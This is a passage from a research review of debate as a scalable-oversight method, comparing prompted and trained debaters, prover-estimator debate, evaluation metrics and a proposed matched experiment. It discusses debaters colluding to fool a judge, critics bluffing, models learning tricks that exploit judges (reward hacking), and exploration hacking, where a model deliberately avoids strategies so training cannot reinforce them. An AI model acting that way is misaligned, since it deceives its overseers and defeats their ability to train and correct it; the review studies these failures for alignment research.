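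A critic that defends wrong solutions is also a simple example of collusion. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate relies on starting with models that don't collude. Training can fairly easily end collusion that comes from a prompt if the critic sometimes disobeys and attacks the wrong solution, because those attempts get more reward. If a model had learned to collude so reliably that it never attacked, training would have no such attempts to reinforce. Kenton and colleagues leave tests of learned misalignment to future work.

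### A critic trained on the correct answers

In the main debates, the critic's reward levelled off early. To find out whether it could do better, Kenton and colleagues froze a proposer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. They tried two rewards:

- For the first, the critic had to support or oppose each solution, and it earned reward for taking the right position.
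- For the second, it earned reward when the judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well with the first reward, including on problems outside its training set, but improved only slowly with the second. The two rewards measure different things, so the gap between the curves doesn't measure how much harder persuasion is. Still, the result suggests that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions more easily than to convince this judge.

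Kenton and colleagues offer two possible reasons without testing them. The judge's votes may not depend on the critique. If all eight votes stay the same whatever the critic writes, every critique gets the same reward and the critic has nothing to learn from. Alternatively, the votes may be too noisy. Suppose one critique gives each vote a 50% chance of being right and a better one gives it a 60% chance. With eight independent votes, the share of right votes typically varies by about 18 percentage points through chance. That is more than the 10-point difference between the critiques, so the better critique would often get the lower reward.

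The task itself may be part of the problem, because a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle whether the final answer is right. In pilot debates on mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that models often reached correct answers through illogical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they were unlikely to have memorised. The paper suggests marking each step against a rubric instead, so that a valid objection to a step counts directly.

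The experiment fits the finding from prompted models that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Training can apparently make the critic better at classifying solutions, at least when there is an answer key, but the judge may still fail to use that improvement. In a prompted debate described in the same post, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n = 0. The judge rejected the objection because it believed the program handled that case separately, but it didn't. Training the critic to find errors better wouldn't have fixed the judge's mistake.

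The main debates also show that researchers can't measure a critic's advantage in the same way after training. Elasky and colleagues compared how accurately the critic and the judge classified solutions, which works if the critic says what it believes. A critic trained to win says that nearly every solution is wrong. If 75% of solutions are correct, a critic that always objects gets a macro-F1 of only 0.20, which would appear to rule out any advantage. Yet in the DeepMind experiments, debate with such a critic did better than no critic. The judge must benefit from the content of the objections, such as a specific step it can check, because the critic's position is no longer informative.

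The requirement that the judge check the critic's claims may also be too strict. The weakened judge could check very little and was easily swayed by the critic's bluffs, but two-turn debates still worked better than training without a critic, possibly because the model trained alone had also learned to exploit the judge. Even an unreliable critic could then be an improvement.

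## Prover-estimator debate trained with reinforcement learning

Prover-estimator debate began with a mathematical proof, not with experiments on prompted models. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions, debaters who play this game well almost always give correct answers. A year later, Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play it, but the models learned almost nothing.

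### Flaws that nobody can find

Some false arguments are hard to refute even when both debaters know they are false. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test and see that she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of those claims must be false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and neither debater can do that. If the rules require her opponent, Bob, to pick the false claim, he can only guess.

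This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Prover-estimator debate addresses it by letting Bob say how unsure he is. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives them probabilities. For example, the claim could be that a calculation of 1,024 steps is correct, which is true only if both halves are correct.

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is.

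2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into its two halves.

3. Bob gives probabilities for the halves. Together these imply a new probability for the whole claim.

4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it moved the other way, she loses and he gains.

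5. Alice chooses one half, and the debate continues with that half as the claim. After ten splits only one step is left, and the judge checks it against Bob's last probability.

Suppose the calculation is correct but Bob gives it only 50%. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then admits that both halves are correct, the implied probability rises to 100% and Alice gains 0.5. To avoid this, he can say there is a 25% chance that only the first half is wrong and a 25% chance that only the second is. The whole claim stays at 50%, so Alice gains nothing yet. But Bob has put each half at 75% when the truth is 100%, so his error has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.25. The rules therefore double the stakes at each split, so that he loses just as much if Alice catches him later as he would have at the start.

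Now suppose one half contains a mistake and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the whole claim 0% and each half 50%, which is consistent because exactly one half is wrong. Alice doesn't know whether 50% is too high or too low for whichever half she chooses, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess the faulty half at every split and would have found the mistake once in 1,024 debates.

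### What the guarantee requires

To win honestly, Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she introduces. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't cause a large error in the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the main claim's probability is off by at most ρε. For the two halves of a correct calculation, ρ is 2, which is why the stakes double. If Alice's argument is unstable, she may lose even when she is right, but Bob can still beat false arguments.

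The proof also requires the judge to be right about the final step and Bob to have more computing power than Alice. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split has to have few subclaims.

Stability also determines how many debates training could require. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of levels of splitting. For the calculation, that is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, as many as there are steps to check, so debate saves no work. Debate does much better on claims with more evidence than they need. If each claim needs only two of three supporting facts and all three are true, ρ is 1.5. Ten levels then contain 59,049 basic facts, but training needs only about 58 debates.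 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that stability of this kind determines exactly which problems such recursive debates can solve efficiently.

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the theorem's original definition of stability. The revised proof still doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him by gradient descent, but each step uses the true answers to the subclaims, which would take exponential computing time to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their algorithm "cannot be run". They have shown that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

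### What a safety case would assume about training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI research agent trained with prover-estimator debate and working inside an AI company. The argument depends on two demanding assumptions about training.

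One assumption is that training reaches an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. A developer can see when rewards stop rising, but the debaters might only have reached a point where small changes to their strategies don't help, even though a very different strategy would. The evidence for this assumption is weak. Efficient algorithms can find equilibria of this leader-and-follower type in games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but a debate between language models is far too large for that. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence that training would avoid getting stuck at such a point.

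The other assumption is that the models explore enough, since training can only reinforce strategies that a model tries. A model might deliberately avoid some strategies so that training doesn't strengthen them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. As one check, they suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back.

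### The experiment in "When Debate Fails"

Guan and Hou, of Harvard, presented their results at an AAAI symposium in June 2026. They used QuALITY, and each debate started from the claim that a particular option was correct. The estimator could read the passage, unlike the judges in earlier QuALITY experiments. At the end of a debate, gpt-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the last subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

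The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, but had separate weights. Each training iteration ran three debates per claim. The estimator trained every iteration using the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover trained every fifth iteration with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against a well-trained opponent.

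Neither the prover nor the estimator improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou concede that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no clear progress.

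In the one published transcript, from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou make a stronger claim in the abstract, that the agents converged to "degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or to equilibria that carried no information. The estimator's repeated 50% fits the second description, but the results don't support the first. The prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything, and Guan and Hou acknowledge that they did not measure obfuscation. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations, which the paper doesn't contain.

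### Could training have reached the equilibrium?

Guan and Hou conclude that the rules can reward honesty at equilibrium but that gradient-based training fails to reach that equilibrium. Their evidence doesn't show that the failure is "structural", as they claim, rather than an artefact of scale or implementation.

The prover got very little training. It was updated every fifth iteration, so 100 iterations gave it only 20 rounds of updates. In the MATS debates on competition maths, the critic developed its misleading habits after about 50 updates, each based on 512 debates. We would also expect a flat KL divergence if the learning rate were too low or the penalty for moving away from the original model were too large. It could also mean that the three debates on a claim usually earned the same reward, which would leave GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

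Guan and Hou describe a simple baseline that could have separated these explanations, in which a single model would learn to answer the questions directly, with reinforcement learning on correct answers as one option. The likely cause would be the training settings if that model had also barely changed, and the debate if it had improved. They report no results for this baseline or for the ordinary two-player debate they also describe. They also don't report the number of runs or random seeds, or whether the final answers became more accurate.

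The estimator's failure is even harder to attribute to the game. It trained directly on labels for whether subclaims were true, against a prover that hardly changed, so its task was close to ordinary supervised learning. The model may be too small to follow a long passage, or the labels may be too noisy, and either would be a problem regardless of the game's equilibrium. The measurements also made the untrained baseline look better than it was, because a debate could count as a perfect Brier score of zero when the untrained estimator failed to give a valid probability.

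The rewards also differed from those in the theorem, where whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Guan and Hou instead rewarded the estimator for matching the checking model's labels, and the prover for finding the estimator's errors and for breaking problems down in ways that led to correct answers. These rewards may be a sensible way to start training, but the theorem was proved for a different game.

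The result could therefore be due to poor tuning, weak models or noisy labels. The larger models also failed, which is slight evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, but their runs were short as well. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which applies only when the prover can answer its own subclaims, its arguments are stable and the debaters are near equilibrium. Guan and Hou write that their results "should not be interpreted as a refutation". A counterexample would need debaters that met all these conditions and still gave wrong answers. The practical worry is that training may never produce such debaters, but one failed set-up with small models is little evidence of that.

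Theory gives better support for the general worry. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know the judge's standards in advance and have to learn them from one verdict per question. They construct problems on which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that in some problems that take d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts force the learner to make on the order of d × k mistakes. These worst cases show that debaters may be unable to reach an equilibrium, but not how often this would happen to language models.

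A more informative experiment would use problems like the 1,024-step calculation, where a program can generate sensible subclaims and check each one. Researchers could first train the estimator until its probabilities were accurate, then train the prover. Guan and Hou propose a similar order for future work, starting with more reliable labels. If training still failed when every part worked separately, their diagnosis would be much more convincing.

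### Does self-play settle down?

Even if both debaters keep learning, they may never settle on a stable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. A player who learns to beat an opponent's rock with paper will soon face scissors and switch back to rock. Each change helps against the latest opponent, but neither player gets better overall. Lechner and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for learning in debate cover only play averaged over time. In rock-paper-scissors, that average can be close to the equilibrium while the current player is easy to beat, and developers normally deploy the current model.

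A steady win rate in self-play could mean that both sides are improving equally, that they are cycling through the same strategies or that they have stopped learning. Cross-play, in which Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from nearby points in training, is more informative. If the debaters were cycling, each new version should have kept beating recent opponents, but the consistent gains stopped well before the end of the run, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

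This is the best evidence so far that debate training can stabilize, but it comes from one run of a much simpler game, with no subclaims or probabilities. A slow cycle could also have gone undetected because the opponents came from such close points in training. Testing late debaters against much earlier ones would help detect a cycle, because a debater that has cycled may lose to an old opponent it once beat.

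Debaters can also settle down without reaching a global equilibrium. Two debaters that are both stuck would produce the same flat cross-play results as debaters at equilibrium. The check proposed by Buhl and colleagues could help tell these cases apart. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a frozen proposer, but they based the critic's reward on the answer key. Running the same experiment with the ordinary debate reward would show whether a critic with more practice could still find a way to beat the proposer.

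## Why prompted and trained results are hard to compare

The experiments that trained debaters also changed the task, the judge, the rules or the measure of success, and any of these changes could explain why their results differ from those of the prompted experiments. Elasky and colleagues don't try to fully reconcile even the earlier prompted studies with each other, because their protocols, tasks and judges vary so much.

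The table lists the main experiments, with the prompted ones first. It includes a small experiment from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) in which some debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked.

| Experiment | Task | Gap | Sides | Judge | Optimisation | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | QuALITY | Information | Assigned | People | None | Judge accuracy |
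| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | QuALITY | Information | Assigned | Models and people | Best-of-N | Judge accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Nine tasks | Both kinds | Mostly assigned | Models | Mostly none | Judge accuracy |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | School maths | Calculator | Assigned | Model | None | Agent score difference |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Code, puzzles | Capability | Chosen | Models | None | Macro-F1 |
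| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Code, puzzles, proofs | Capability | Proposer chooses | Models | Best-of-N | Proposer accuracy |
| Anthropic, 2023 | QuALITY | Information | Assigned | Model, trained on correct answers | PPO | Judge accuracy |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | QuALITY | Information | Assigned | Model, fine-tuned and then fixed | DPO variant | Judge accuracy |
| MATS runs, 2026 | Competition maths | Capability (one judge of two) | Proposer chooses | Fixed models | Online reinforcement learning | Proposer accuracy |
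| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Competition maths | Capability | Proposer chooses | Fixed model | Online reinforcement learning | Proposer accuracy, MCC |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | QuALITY | Judge stronger | Prover and estimator | Fixed models | GRPO | Estimator's accuracy and Brier score |

No two rows in the table differ only in how the debaters were trained. The closest matches are the QuALITY experiments that hid the story from the judge and assigned each debater a side, but those also used different debaters and judges.

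Every training run begins with something close to a prompted experiment, because the model hasn't yet learned from the judge. Researchers can therefore make a fair comparison between results from before and after training within one run. To learn whether prompted debates could have predicted which method would train the better model, they would have to compare several methods both before and after training.

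### Accurate verdicts or accurate answers

Most of the prompted studies report judge accuracy, while the 2026 maths runs mainly report proposer accuracy. A rise in judge accuracy can be meaningless when the proposer chooses its own answers.

A better proposer can raise judge accuracy even if the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts every solution. If the proposer is right on 60% of problems, so is the judge. Replacing the proposer with one that is right on 75% raises judge accuracy to 75%. The judge's verdicts couldn't have trained the better proposer, because every solution gets the same reward.

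| Measure | Proposer right on 60% | Proposer right on 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MCC | 0 | 0 |

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy rewards a judge that defaults to one verdict, and consultancy pushes judges towards agreeing with the proposer. Macro-F1 gives such a judge a low score, but the score still rises slightly when the proposer improves. This has little effect on a comparison of debate and consultancy if the proposers are equally good in both, as they roughly were in that study. It would matter more in a graph of a training run, because the proposer can improve during training.

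Kenton and colleagues chose the MCC for their 2026 runs because it uses all four combinations of verdict and truth, detects judge hacking by either side, and depends less than accuracy on how many solutions are correct. Let a be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, b the share of wrong ones it accepts, p the share of solutions that are correct and q the share that the judge accepts overall. Then

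MCC = (a − b) √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

The MCC therefore has the same sign as a − b, the quantity that determines which way the judge's rewards push the proposer.

The MCC can still mislead, partly because it changes somewhat with how often the proposer is right, even if the judge accepts the same shares of correct and wrong solutions. A judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.71 when the proposer is right 60% of the time, and 0.56 when it is right 90% of the time. Between 65% and 75%, roughly the range in the DeepMind runs, the same judge's MCC falls only from 0.70 to 0.68, so this effect can't explain a large decline there.

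The MCC also pools all the problems, while many training algorithms compare attempts at the same problem. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. The proposer solves 90% of the easy ones, and the judge accepts 90% of the solutions to them, right or wrong. On the hard ones, both rates are 30%. The MCC is then 0.38, because the judge accepts more solutions to the easy problems, and those solutions are more often right. But on any given problem the judge accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, so on average the proposer learns nothing from the judge's verdicts. Calculating a − b separately for each problem would reveal this.

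### Scoring methods that have no opponent

When a single model argues to the judge, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on which answers the model defends. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with OpenTrust, an imaginary method in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore be more than 90% accurate without checking anything.

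Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The researcher runs the method twice on each question, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. If p_T is the judge's probability for the true answer in the first run and p_F its probability for the false answer in the second, then

agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

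If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the truthful model's answer and 0.6 to the lying model's answer, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. In OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0.

In consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate conversations and needn't add up to 1. In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, they must add up to 1, because both runs produce the same transcript with the roles swapped. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8, it gives the false one 0.2, and the agent score difference is about 1.39. For such debates, the agent score difference and judge accuracy measure much the same thing, so the older debate figures remain informative, but the comparison with consultancy needs correcting.

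The measure also gives a fair score to a judge that hears no arguments, based on how strongly it already favours the true answer. In a trial with 100 questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate did better than every other method. Consultancy, in which the judge could converse with the model, did worse than the judge alone. These results use Brier scores, which can't become infinite, instead of logarithms.

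The agent score difference is the measure used with prompted models that comes closest to the incentive a model faces in training. However, it relies on a model that was told to lie and has had no practice at it, so training could raise p_F. A proposer's wrong answers are also often honest mistakes, and a judge that spots deliberate lies may not be equally good at spotting mistakes.

### Sides, judges and tasks

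Assigning sides to the debaters prevents judges from simply trusting a model that is usually right, as they could in practice. That strategy can be hard to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested 192 people on difficult questions and told them that GPT-4 would usually but not always be correct. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

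Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people helped by a model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that will stop helping once models know everything their judges know. A method that looks good when models are assigned sides could therefore do worse than simply deferring to the model when models choose their answers.

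An improvement in judge accuracy also means different things in different training experiments, because Anthropic kept training its judge while Arnesen and colleagues kept theirs fixed. The maths experiments used judges with no special training for the role, so their judges are the most similar to those in ordinary prompted studies.

Task difficulty also confounds the comparison. Kenton and colleagues, for example, objected that the MATS problems were too easy. Elasky and colleagues found that most existing tests were either too easy or badly labelled, and used the hardest ones with checkable answers. Arcadia Alignment picked questions that its debater rarely or only sometimes solved. These choices are sensible, but they tie each result to a range of difficulty that suited one model. With a stronger model, debate might show no benefit under the same rules and on the same questions.

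### Training methods, limits and tuning

Debaters described as "trained" have had very different amounts of optimisation. Arnesen and colleagues collected two batches of speeches, while online reinforcement learning scores speeches continuously. Training methods also differ in which weights they update. Kenton and colleagues updated all of their model's weights, and list this among the differences from the MATS runs. Another method, which takes less computation, adds small sets of weights called adapters and trains only those. Nobody has compared these methods on the same debate, so when one run shows judge hacking and another doesn't, the training method may be the reason.

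Step counts are hard to compare between training runs, because the number of debates per step and the learning rate can differ. Kenton and colleagues report training progress only as a percentage of the run.

The length limits also differ. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words for a whole transcript, while the DeepMind critics had 50 to 150 words. A prompted critic that helps the judge with a long explanation might be useless at 100 words, and a critic that is harmless at that length might do harm if it had 1,000.

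Researchers rarely give the baselines as much attention as debate. The MATS team worked harder on its debate prompts than on its baseline prompts, and the DeepMind runs used different learning rates for debate and the baseline. Prompted results are also sensitive to tuning. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, a simpler prompt nearly halved debate's lead for one pair of models.

Finally, training results come from very few runs. Testing a prompted model on more questions reduces the uncertainty in the result, but testing a trained model on 10,000 problems only measures that one run more precisely and doesn't show how other runs would turn out. The published MATS curves come from one random seed, and the DeepMind comparison uses eight runs in total. If judge hacking appears in a third of runs, a single run has a two-in-three chance of not showing it, and there is a 30% chance that none of three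 runs will show it.

### Why win rates don't show progress

A self-play win rate can stay flat whether both debaters are improving or neither is. For example, when two copies of a debater argue assigned sides against each other, each copy wins half of the debates on average, however skilled they are.

Cross-play can separate these cases. Suppose a proposer wins 60% of debates against its own critic at both the start and end of training. If the late proposer beats the early critic 80% of the time, and the early proposer beats the late critic 35% of the time, both have improved.

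Elo gains from different experiments aren't directly comparable. The win rates of Arnesen and colleagues' debaters at New York University correspond to a gain of roughly 260 Elo points, compared with about 100 for Anthropic's. But a rating only measures success against particular opponents in front of a particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues also decided each match by averaging the judge's confidence over two debates with the sides swapped. This reduces the role of luck, so the better debater wins more often and the gap in ratings grows.

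### Does a good judge give good training?

Prompted experiments measure a judge on existing debates. Experiments outside debate suggest that a judge that does well on those may not be a good source of reward.

Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate the 0-to-9 scores that gpt-oss-120b gave to other models' answers. They measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then trained models against each judge and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

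| Judge | Agreement on existing answers | gpt-oss-120b's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasons first, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Fell in the end |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell in the end |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning, given a marking guide | 89.7 | Fell in the end |

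The two judges with almost identical agreement had opposite effects, and models learned to exploit the judge with the highest agreement. The rising scores don't prove the answers improved, because models trained against reasoning judges sometimes learned to fool gpt-oss-120b too. Agreement probably predicted so little because the existing answers contained few attempts to exploit the judge, whereas training produces more and more of them.

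Measurements before training can still be useful if they include those attempts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare a maths answer with a reference solution and sometimes accept meaningless answers. For each kind of meaningless answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it to get what they call its exposure. If a model writes 256 answers per step, a kind that makes up 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A kind that makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times, so the model should learn the more common kind first, even though the judge accepts a smaller share of those answers.

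In the main experiments, models learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs. The trick that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The group also recorded predictions before ten further runs and named the right trick in nine.

Lyu and colleagues summarise the main runs with AUROC, the probability that a trick the model learned ranks above one it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Exposure scored 0.974, while the judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379. But overall accuracy is a single number for each judge, so it can't rank one trick above another. The acceptance rate is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.937.

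The tricks became common only on hard problems. The training algorithm scales each reward by how unusual it is within a group of eight attempts. An accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if the judge rejects the other seven, but only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six of the eight. When honest attempts nearly always fail, training therefore reinforces a successful trick very strongly.

Researchers could count how often a prompted critic in a debate makes a baseless objection and how often the objection changes the verdict. They can't get either number from judge accuracy alone. But this method only works for tricks that someone has already thought of and that the model sometimes uses. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to teach them to the model before training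 began. Models without this preparation didn't learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps.

### A matched experiment

A direct test would hold everything except the optimisation constant. It could work like this.

1. Choose one model, one task with a hidden answer key, one fixed judge and one set of prompts. Use the same length limits throughout, and spend the same effort on tuning every method.

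2. Run prompted debates under at least four sets of rules, such as no critic, a critique, a critique with a rebuttal, and a rebuttal followed by a final critique. Measure how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones on the same problem.

3. Apply best-of-N to the same model, with several values of N, first to the proposer alone and then to both sides.

4. Write down which rules should produce the most accurate proposer, which should lead to judge hacking and roughly when.

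5. Train the model under each set of rules with several random seeds. Where there is a critic, train it in some runs and keep it fixed in others.

6. Show the results to a second judge from another developer, and repeat the training with that judge supplying the reward.

The number of sets of rules compared matters as much as the number of seeds. A random guess would pick the better of two sets half the time, but would rank four sets correctly only about 4% of the time, because there are 24 possible orders.

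The comparison should be between models that have moved equally far from the starting point. Best-of-N can't move a model as far as a long training run can, so it can only stand in for the early part of training. Gao and colleagues found that distance is an imperfect basis for comparing the two methods, so a second comparison should be between models whose average scores from the judge have risen equally, to see whether their accuracy has too.

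The results would show whether the critic needs training, and whether experiments that use less compute can replace training runs. If prompted debates rank the rules correctly, researchers could use them to choose between protocols, even if the measured differences are too large or too small. If only best-of-N ranks the rules correctly, its extra compute would be justified. If neither does, developers will have to train models to find out whether a protocol works.

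Such an experiment is affordable with small models. It would need seven set-ups: one with a lone proposer, and three kinds of debate, each with either a fixed or a trained critic. Five seeds each would mean 35 runs, or 70 with two judges. The four-turn MATS runs cost about $250 per 100 steps. At that price, 70 runs of 100 steps would cost $17,500, not much more than a single pass of Arcadia's best-of-N experiment with a much more expensive debater. Longer runs would cost proportionately more.

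Each experiment in the table has some of these parts. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare best-of-N with full training runs, and that comparison would supply more of them.
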